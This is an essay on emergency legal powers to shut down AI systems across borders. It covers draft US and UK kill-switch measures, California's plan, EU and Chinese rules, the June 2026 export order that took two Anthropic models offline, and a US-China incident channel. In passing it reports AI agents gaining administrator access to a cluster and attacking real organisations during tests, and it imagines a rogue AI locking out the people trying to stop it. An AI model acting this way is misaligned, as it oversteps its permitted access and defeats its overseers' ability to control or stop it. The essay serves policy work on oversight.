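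Bambauer and Nguyen (2026), in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, accuse the bill's supporters of making policy from science fiction. They describe a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A legal duty to maintain a software switch would do little good at that point. The scenario is less fanciful than they suggest, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's clusters in July. Colgan and colleagues make a related argument that current American proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

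### Britain's proposal to shut down data centres

Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, tabled *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* with eleven co-sponsors, drawn from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and independents. The amendment would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one.

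The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach or failure of relevant computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This test is harder to meet than the American draft's "loss of control", but the minister could act before the worst harm had happened.

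Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Before resuming operations after a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days. If an operator failed to comply, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could award compensation.

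An order to the building's operator would work even on stolen or open-weight copies. But the amendment, like the American draft, concerns AI that people already use. It applies to systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it would probably not have covered the agents that attacked real organisations in July while AISI was testing them.

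The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026, and in September the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The headline of Craig Hale's TechRadar report, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026), quotes the argument that Britain is "still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

A provider could indeed keep serving British users from abroad, but that's a poor reason for the government to have no power over data centres in Britain. A foreign government dealing with copies of a model in several countries would need somebody in London who could lawfully act on its request.

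### California's plan

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued by Governor Gavin Newsom on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but did not itself create any power to order a shutdown. The proposals the agency had to assess included a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent verification organisation regularly checking that it works. They also included widening the definition of the safety incidents that companies must report to cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents, which the federal draft leaves in doubt.

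Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The state could therefore learn of a dangerous model before anyone sold it.

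The Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power as applying to systems that state officials "deem dangerous". A statute would need a firmer test. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Approving the organisations that would verify the switches may take longer, since the executive order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 just to publish the approval criteria.

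A California law would matter well beyond the state because, according to the executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there. A state official might therefore be able to stop a model that people use on every continent. Congress could still limit what California does. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would as introduced bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California would rely on those measures to learn that a model needed to be stopped. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline in November that would keep more protective state laws, but no bill text has followed.

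### Powers in the European Union and China

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

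The procedure is better suited to handling a faulty product than an attack in progress. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

The European law applies only to the European market, so an American company could comply by closing the service to Europeans and running it for everyone else. Europe would in effect have cut off its own access. This would protect Europeans from bad answers or dangerous advice, but an agent running in Virginia could still attack computers in Paris.

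Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service if a violation is serious or the company refuses to correct it. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. China's Cybersecurity Law lets the government temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public-security incident, with the approval of the State Council, the country's cabinet. The drafters of both laws were more concerned with online content and public order than with runaway AI agents, but officials could presumably use either law in an AI emergency. The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

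### What happens outside the country that gives the order

Suppose DHS orders an American developer to shut down a model worldwide, and a Norwegian hospital uses that model to summarise patients' records. The developer would have to notify the hospital as far as practicable, but the draft does not require anyone to tell the Norwegian government. The Secretary consults the Commerce Department and the intelligence services but has no duty to consult the State Department. The draft's only reference to the world outside the United States is a provision letting DHS conduct investigations there, consistent with applicable law. The British amendment also requires no report to any foreign government, only one to Parliament.

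Neither text bars American officials from calling Oslo, and in practice they might well do so. But officials handling an emergency will have little time, and they will probably attend first to the steps the law requires.

The lack of a duty to inform would do more harm if the model had been attacking organisations abroad. Victims may not know that anything has happened, as in Anthropic's incidents. Under the draft, the developer's incident report would go to DHS, which could withhold the nonpublic parts from freedom-of-information requests. The draft has no provision for warning the countries where the victims are.

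An order might also single out one country. DHS could tell a company to suspend a "use pattern" it had identified as a risk, and nothing in the draft prevents that pattern from being all requests from that country. DHS would first have to establish that a covered incident had occurred, and a court could find the measure disproportionate. The excluded country would have no right under the Act to see the evidence or petition for reconsideration, so its best hope would be an appeal by the company.

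Since the draft Act has no procedure for lifting an order, the Norwegian hospital would also not know when its service might return. Norway's government could ask the US government through diplomatic channels, but the Act would not require a reply.

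## The June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night, no customer anywhere in the world could use either, because of an order from the US government. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

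Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened after the government received the Amazon researchers' report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls when Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding as narrow and minor, and does not mention a request to withdraw anything. But Politico has reported that the administration made such requests and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted them, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

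The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account of the letter. Lutnick required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass.

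### From a ban on foreigners to a shutdown

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order covered organisations incorporated abroad and everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, wherever they were. A Canadian student in Boston could no longer use Fable 5, nor could Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but its staff would presumably now have needed a US licence to use the model.

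On paper this was an access cut-off, since Americans could have kept the service. But the order took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a request comes from, but not the user's nationality. Checking was even harder for business customers with shared access keys. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that internal tools and autonomous agents could also pass foreign employees' requests to the controlled models. Because a mistake could lead to prosecution, Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. Reddie (2026) remarks in passing in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that this may also have served a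 political purpose.

The ban on foreigners was poorly suited to the danger officials had in mind, because an American criminal could exploit a weakness in the safeguards as easily as a foreign one. The letter would have let the American keep access. Only the worldwide shutdown, which the letter did not ask for, cut off both.

Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But people had been using it for only three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed in service, so most users could go back to what they had used the week before. Companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model had more to repair. The episode gives little idea of what would happen if a country lost a model that its hospitals had relied on for a year.

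### How access returned

American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to a list of approved entities and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. According to Bove, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were approved. For several days, selected American organisations could use a leading tool for finding software weaknesses while Anthropic's international partners, including those in allied countries, could not.

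The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. S&P Global (2026) calls this a partial reversal. Anthropic says the controls had ended, although it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more partners in the US and abroad. At least one foreign government body, AISI, was running Mythos 5 by late July.

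As one concession, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The company reported that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. As another concession, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models before release, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a common security standard for the industry. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, refers to an agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks".

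None of the published terms concerned users' nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the government's concern about foreign access. It seems likely that nationality was never the main worry and that officials used it because export control law let them act on it.

Anthropic also argued that the order could not have kept foreign actors from obtaining the capability in question. In its tests, several weaker models could produce every result in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a Chinese family of open-weight models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. It added that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

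The controls that followed were less formal. In the last week of June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had already told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was asked in Congress what would make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that declines to volunteer therefore has to consider that it might receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

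### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS regulates goods, software and technical information that have both civilian and military uses. Sending such an item out of the United States is an export. BIS also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If an engineer in Texas gives controlled blueprints to an Indian colleague there, the law treats the blueprints as having been exported to India.

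When someone abroad uses Fable 5, the model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and only the user's request and the model's answer cross the border. BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and the agency has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover them.

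The Commerce Department might defend its order in two ways. It could point to distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. The rival would gain part of what the original model can do, so access would amount to a slow release. The Harvard essay counters that, for ordinary software, the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule even though skilled engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

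The department could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include certain hacking tools, and a provider releases an answer to the person who asked for it. Rozenshtein raised this possibility on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter imposed the licence requirement on the two models and did not mention particular answers. The argument would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking all foreigners, including those with harmless requests.

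The department's authority is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since they handle the technology itself. For everyone else, it looks doubtful. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible on its face before the letter was public, but the Harvard essay, which addresses the letter's wording, concludes that the authority is novel and uncertain.

The rule that Lutnick cited makes the order look even weaker. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the agency inform a single company that it needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" of an item reaching military intelligence in certain countries, including Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. BIS reviews applications under the rule with a presumption of denial. It is difficult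 to see how a rule about these countries' military intelligence could justify cutting off a Danish drug maker. The Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters, known as "is informed" letters, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

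### Notice, evidence and appeal

Lutnick also relied on a section of the United States Code about emerging technologies. It allows the Commerce Department to impose interim controls by telling a company that it needs a licence. But the controls are for technologies that the government has identified through a process that involves the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and includes a public comment period.

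Four members of the House, including Ted Lieu, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether his department had followed that process. Their questions, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), also covered the evidence of military-intelligence use, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to restore access. Kessler later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because other departments review licence applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters. His answer doesn't settle whether anyone had properly identified the two models as an emerging technology, though he may be right about the letters in general.

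Anthropic therefore got no formal notice before the order took effect, and the rule does not require BIS to show a company its evidence. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and when members pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, so the evaluation was not independent.

The order was also hard to challenge in court. The United States Code exempts most export control decisions from the general laws that require agencies to consult the public and allow courts to review their actions. Anyone challenging such an order has to argue on other grounds, for example that the department exceeded its powers.

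On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that using a hosted model is not a release, and that the models count as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic restrictions. The second argument may be stronger than the Harvard essay suggests. The essay treats that protection as a feature of sanctions law that the export regulations lack, but the section on emerging technologies that Lutnick cited has an exception for whatever the protection covers. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. The case ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

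Allies had even less of a role than the company. Once the US government identifies an emerging technology, the State Department must propose adding it to the control lists that the United States shares with other countries. If those countries don't add it within three years, the United States may decide to keep its own control in place without them. This consultation can come long after a control takes effect, and neither provision that Lutnick cited required him to warn foreign governments beforehand. The State Department didn't have to approve the letter either, so the officials who deal with allies may have had no say in it.

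### Evian and Brussels

The order came just before the G7 summit in Evian, France. Western allies arrived unsettled, according to Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026), which treated the order as confirming European fears about an American kill switch. The leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to advanced American models but did not reach a decision.

In late June, the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a Western supply chain for AI. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reports that the EU's most senior digital policy official, Roberto Viola, travelled to Washington to sign the declaration. His main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he did not get even an informal promise. Washington had been more flexible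 about the EU's own exports. France had held up the EU's entry until it received informal assurances that members would not have to copy American controls on chip technology.

The order strengthened the case in Brussels for technology that Europe controls itself. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, later dismissed such ambitions as backward and counterproductive, but he did not address why Europeans had them.

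### Coercion or a clumsy safety measure

Reiners considers the European fears overblown. He thinks the administration reacted hastily to a suspected safety bypass and used export controls because it had no other tool. If it wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could do so without forcing some of America's most valuable companies to turn away customers.

Events mostly support his view of the motive. The published letters show no sign that Washington wanted anything from a foreign government. American customers lost the models too, and the administration had its own reason to settle quickly, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. It relented after Anthropic changed a filter and promised closer cooperation.

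Some Americans suspected that the order was instead meant to punish Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness and called it "simply cartoonish" either way. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. That might not reassure foreign customers, because a service that can be cut off over a dispute between Washington and its supplier is unreliable even if nobody meant to harm them.

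Congress had given the administration no statute for the purpose, but that only partly excuses the order, because officials still chose how to use export controls. They could have limited the licence requirement to the countries named in the rule, or given Anthropic a few days to separate its users.

Those who saw the order as proof of American power have a stronger case about what the US can do than about what it intended. The government took two models offline worldwide within hours by sending one letter. Anthropic disagreed with the order and had good legal arguments against it, but it complied first, as companies facing criminal penalties usually do. The government's practical power over a provider therefore does not depend on whether a court would eventually uphold the order.

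Deliberately cutting off a single country would also be easier than carrying out the June order. Americans lost access in June because Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, but providers already restrict their services by region, as Anthropic does with China. An order to stop serving one country would not affect American customers and would cost the provider only a small part of its revenue. Reiners's point that a shutoff would be self-destructive therefore applies much more to the June order than to a targeted one. He still believes Washington reserves the right to exploit its dominance when convenient, and he wants it to guarantee its allies access.

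He also writes that American controls on frontier models "have only tightened" since the summit. That is hard to reconcile with the end of the export controls on 30 June, and the news report he links to is from 13 June, before the leaders met. His description fits the informal requests and the voluntary scheme better, because when a developer quietly agrees to limit a release, a foreign customer has no licence to apply for and no published order to contest.

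The power still had limits. The letter covered two models from one company, and a customer in Paris could have switched to an OpenAI model the same evening. Only orders to all the leading American developers would have left that customer without an American alternative. Even then, Chinese open-weight models would have been available, and Reiners thinks Europeans may find them irresistible because they are cheap, perform comparably and are beyond Washington's reach. Customers who switch to them will be using models that nobody can recall in an emergency.

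## How states would warn and consult each other in an AI emergency

Stopping an AI system that runs in several countries takes at least six steps. Somebody has to detect the incident, trace it to a particular system, notify the other governments, agree with them on how serious it is, get matching requests to the companies involved, and confirm that the system has stopped. No international agreement yet sets out such a procedure for AI, and at every step somebody has a reason to withhold information.

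### From the first sign to a joint stop

In the earlier example, thieves run a stolen American model on rented machines in the United States, Germany and Malaysia. Suppose a hospital in Hamburg is the first to notice the attacks. Its technicians can see an intruder in their network but cannot tell that it is an AI system. Germany's cybersecurity agency would have to compare logs from several victims to find that out. Some victims would rather not admit to a breach, and others won't have noticed one, like the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in the summer.

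If an incident begins inside an AI company, the company holds most of the evidence. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, that governments "cannot coordinate responses to threats they cannot see". As a stopgap, they suggest that outsiders monitor AI systems through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch a market before they inspect a firm's books. Such monitoring would probably have missed the summer's incidents, which began in private tests.

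Tracing an attack means finding out which model is responsible and where it is running. Deciding who is to blame is a separate question that can wait. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. By that evening a researcher had stopped it from spreading by buying a web domain. Governments formally blamed a group linked to North Korea only months later. In the Hamburg case, investigators would need the cloud providers' records and samples of the system's output for the American developer to compare with its own model. The developer may not want to confirm that thieves have its most valuable asset, and an intelligence service may refuse to explain how it traced the traffic.

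A useful warning to other governments could be very short, describing what the system is doing, where it seems to be running, whether it is still active and what the sender wants done. But it might reveal a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, or how capable an unreleased model is. Withholding a warning can also cause disruption. During WannaCry, some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice came too late.

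To agree on an assessment, officials from the three countries need to see the same logs, which contain customers' data and trade secrets. They may still disagree, as Anthropic and the US government did in June about the seriousness of the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Agreeing on an assessment with China would be harder. Wilkinson and colleagues believe that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. American developers would also be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors.

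Each government would then approach the companies on its own territory under its own law. A government without a shutdown law could only ask them to cooperate. The requests have to name the right accounts, take effect at the same hour and give the same instructions about preserving evidence, or one provider may wipe a machine that investigators elsewhere need. Sharing the list of accounts with more people makes the thieves more likely to hear about it.

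Confirmation is the hardest step for outsiders to check. Providers can report that they have closed the accounts, and victims can report that the attacks have ended, but neither report proves that nobody kept a copy of the model. A government might want to keep one, since its intelligence service would be interested in a model that can break into hospital networks.

### What the United States and China agreed

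Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the Chinese and US governments agreed to set up an incident channel for AI and a dialogue on its risks and benefits. They published separate statements. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' statement, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has three sentences on AI.

The White House published the American version in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times article, quotes both the American and Chinese versions. The White House calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and describes the channel as one for "SI incidents", while the Chinese version uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The White House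 promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing promised it "in November 2026".

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement doesn't mention this. The difference is harmless for now, but it could cause trouble if a later official took the term literally and argued that the channel was only for machines more capable than people. That would exclude a fairly ordinary AI agent that had escaped human control.

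More importantly, neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. According to EconoTimes, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the channel in talks before the summit, wants each country to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own models causes serious trouble. Bessent's description leaves open whether the United States could also use the channel to ask about a Chinese model that was attacking American computers, which may be a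 more likely reason to call than a problem with its own model.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. If an AI agent broke into one state's defence network, the break-in could look like an attack by the other state. Officials would then have to decide quickly whether to use the military line, the AI channel or both.

Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw these working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability more durable (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Trump described the relationship differently when he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An incident channel has to work at any hour, including when neither leader is available.

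### What happened in November

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the new dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The leaders met for about an hour, but it is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session.

The only AI result Bessent announced afterwards concerned weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first described an agreement that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then a narrower one that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The report does not mention the dialogue or the channel. A week later, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)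 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent's account includes no obligation for either country to warn the other about a runaway civilian system. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. A Chinese official who reported an incident at such a data centre would reveal to Washington where those chips were. The next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

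A channel between two governments also leaves out most of the countries that an incident could affect. It would not help the hospital in Hamburg unless the US government passed the warning on.

### Lessons from the Moscow–Washington hotline

Some commentators have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American officials had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages.

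When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the Washington-Moscow hotline to tell Soviet leaders that US aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate and were not joining the war. An AI channel could prevent a similar misunderstanding if a developer's test got out of control. If Washington told Beijing within the hour that an intrusion came from an American company's experiment, and Chinese officials believed it, they would have less reason to treat the intrusion as an attack by the US government.

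The hotline's technical failures were easy to fix. Its cable broke several times, once when a Finnish farmer ploughed through it, and the two countries later added satellite links. Political failures were harder to fix. When President Carter used the line in December 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops. In April 1986 Moscow had a working line to Washington, but the world learned of the Chernobyl disaster after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation.

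More recently, in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China objected to the political atmosphere, which is likely to be at its worst in the kind of emergency the AI channel is for.

In response to Chernobyl, states adopted a convention within five months that obliges them to notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross borders. Neither the American nor the Chinese statement of September 2026 contains a comparable duty.

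### Lessons from the World Health Organization

Governments already have such a duty for disease. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO's director-general then consults a committee of experts and decides whether to declare one. A declaration gives all member states the same signal, which the US–China channel would not.

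The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask the state concerned to verify them. This power mattered at the end of 2019, when WHO staff learned of the Wuhan outbreak from a statement on the city health authority's website. An AI body with the same power could have asked the US government about the Hugging Face intrusion as soon as Hugging Face announced it, instead of waiting for OpenAI to make the connection.

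The WHO has often been late to declare emergencies. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO didn't declare an emergency until August. In January 2020 its committee on the new coronavirus was split, and the director-general waited another week to declare one. Even a week's delay would make a declaration useless against an AI agent that can copy itself in hours.

The declaration of 30 January 2020 didn't produce a common response either, because the WHO can only recommend measures. Sweden relied largely on voluntary restraint, China on strict quarantines, and New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus. Wilkinson and colleagues blame weak institutions, disputes over the origin of the disease and governments that put their own supplies first. If states' responses to an AI emergency varied as much, a few countries could keep the system going by leaving their data centres running.

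States that give prompt warning may be penalized for it. South African scientists reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and by the next day Britain had announced a ban on flights from the region. Similarly, if a country reported a dangerous AI system, customers abroad could drop its companies' models before anyone had established the facts. A notification agreement would therefore need to protect the state giving the warning, for example by having other states promise to consult it before restricting its services.

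### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues argued that rapid progress on international AI governance may become possible only after a disaster. In their view, the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty, middle powers care more about access to the technology than about limits on it, and international bodies lack expertise and enforcement power. A crisis could change this for a while, because leaders would have less time to decide and opponents would find it harder to block a decision.

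After the financial crash of 2008, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. All the major economies had suffered at once, their governments understood how the crisis had spread, and they already had central banks and finance ministries with the authority to act. After the WannaCry ransomware attack, Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 did far more damage than WannaCry and still left few lasting arrangements for handling the next emergency.

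Wilkinson and colleagues compared only three crises, chosen for their variety, so their comparison can't show how often a disaster leads to agreement. It does suggest what to look for. The summer's break-ins did not meet the conditions of 2008, because they all involved American developers' models and did little visible damage. The United States and China still agreed on a channel nine weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

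On the day of that disclosure, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the two governments were already planning AI talks, and Trump and Xi had discussed AI regulation in May. The break-ins may have made the channel more urgent, but they did not start the process. A modest agreement was evidently possible without a catastrophe, which fits the paper's concession that limited coordination can happen in narrow areas. Its argument is more convincing for commitments that require governments to give up something significant, above all a binding agreement to stop development.

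A crisis would also affect who writes the rules. After 2008, poorer economies had little influence over the new financial rules, although the crash had hurt them too. In an AI crisis, the states whose companies run the models would probably write the first drafts of any new rules. Wilkinson and colleagues think middle powers could gain some influence by offering neutral venues and using their control over parts of the supply chain. They also suggest shared forensic centres for states that cannot investigate an incident themselves, which would at least give those states their own view of the evidence.

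### Ready-made agreements and agreed triggers

If agreement will be possible for only a few weeks, governments should have a draft ready beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues want states to settle their main obligations in advance through "off-the-shelf" agreements, which would have separate modules for different kinds of crisis and be enforced through existing bodies where possible. They cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, which governments could adopt comparatively quickly because an American-led draft had been ready for years when political support arrived.

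For an emergency shutdown, such a draft could set out what a warning should contain, whom to contact, the deadline for a reply and the conditions for restarting a service. Governments are more likely to agree on these routine details before anyone knows whose model will be at fault. But a text that states have prepared and not signed binds nobody, so a government could ignore it in an emergency.

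The paper also proposes agreed "red lines" that would activate particular protocols. If somebody used AI to design a biological weapon, for example, states would start sharing reports of the threat. Each government would also have domestic emergency powers that took effect automatically under defined conditions, subject to courts and transparency rules. It could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a system and alert its counterparts abroad.

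The threshold for a trigger depends on the response it sets off. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a call between technical staff, so an AI agent's first unauthorised connection to a foreign network could be enough to prompt a call. The threshold for switching off a service used by hospitals has to be much higher, and an automatic shutoff would be hard to defend as long as nobody can reliably measure an AI system's intentions.

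### Who would do the work

Wilkinson and colleagues see the national AI safety and security institutes, such as Britain's AISI, as the best candidates to become trusted technical authorities in a crisis. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with the leading developers. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving them formal crisis duties, more money and cross-border rapid-response teams like those the WHO sends to outbreaks.

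The institutes have the right skills, but events in the summer and autumn exposed two weaknesses. AI agents that AISI was testing attacked real organisations in July, so the institute might have to assess an emergency it caused. Its American counterpart, CAISI, belongs to the department that imposed the June export order, so foreign governments may doubt its independence. The paper proposes building the teams first among allies, such as the G7 or the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners. That is practical, but the institutes' international network does not include China, so the most difficult warnings would still have to go through the new bilateral channel.

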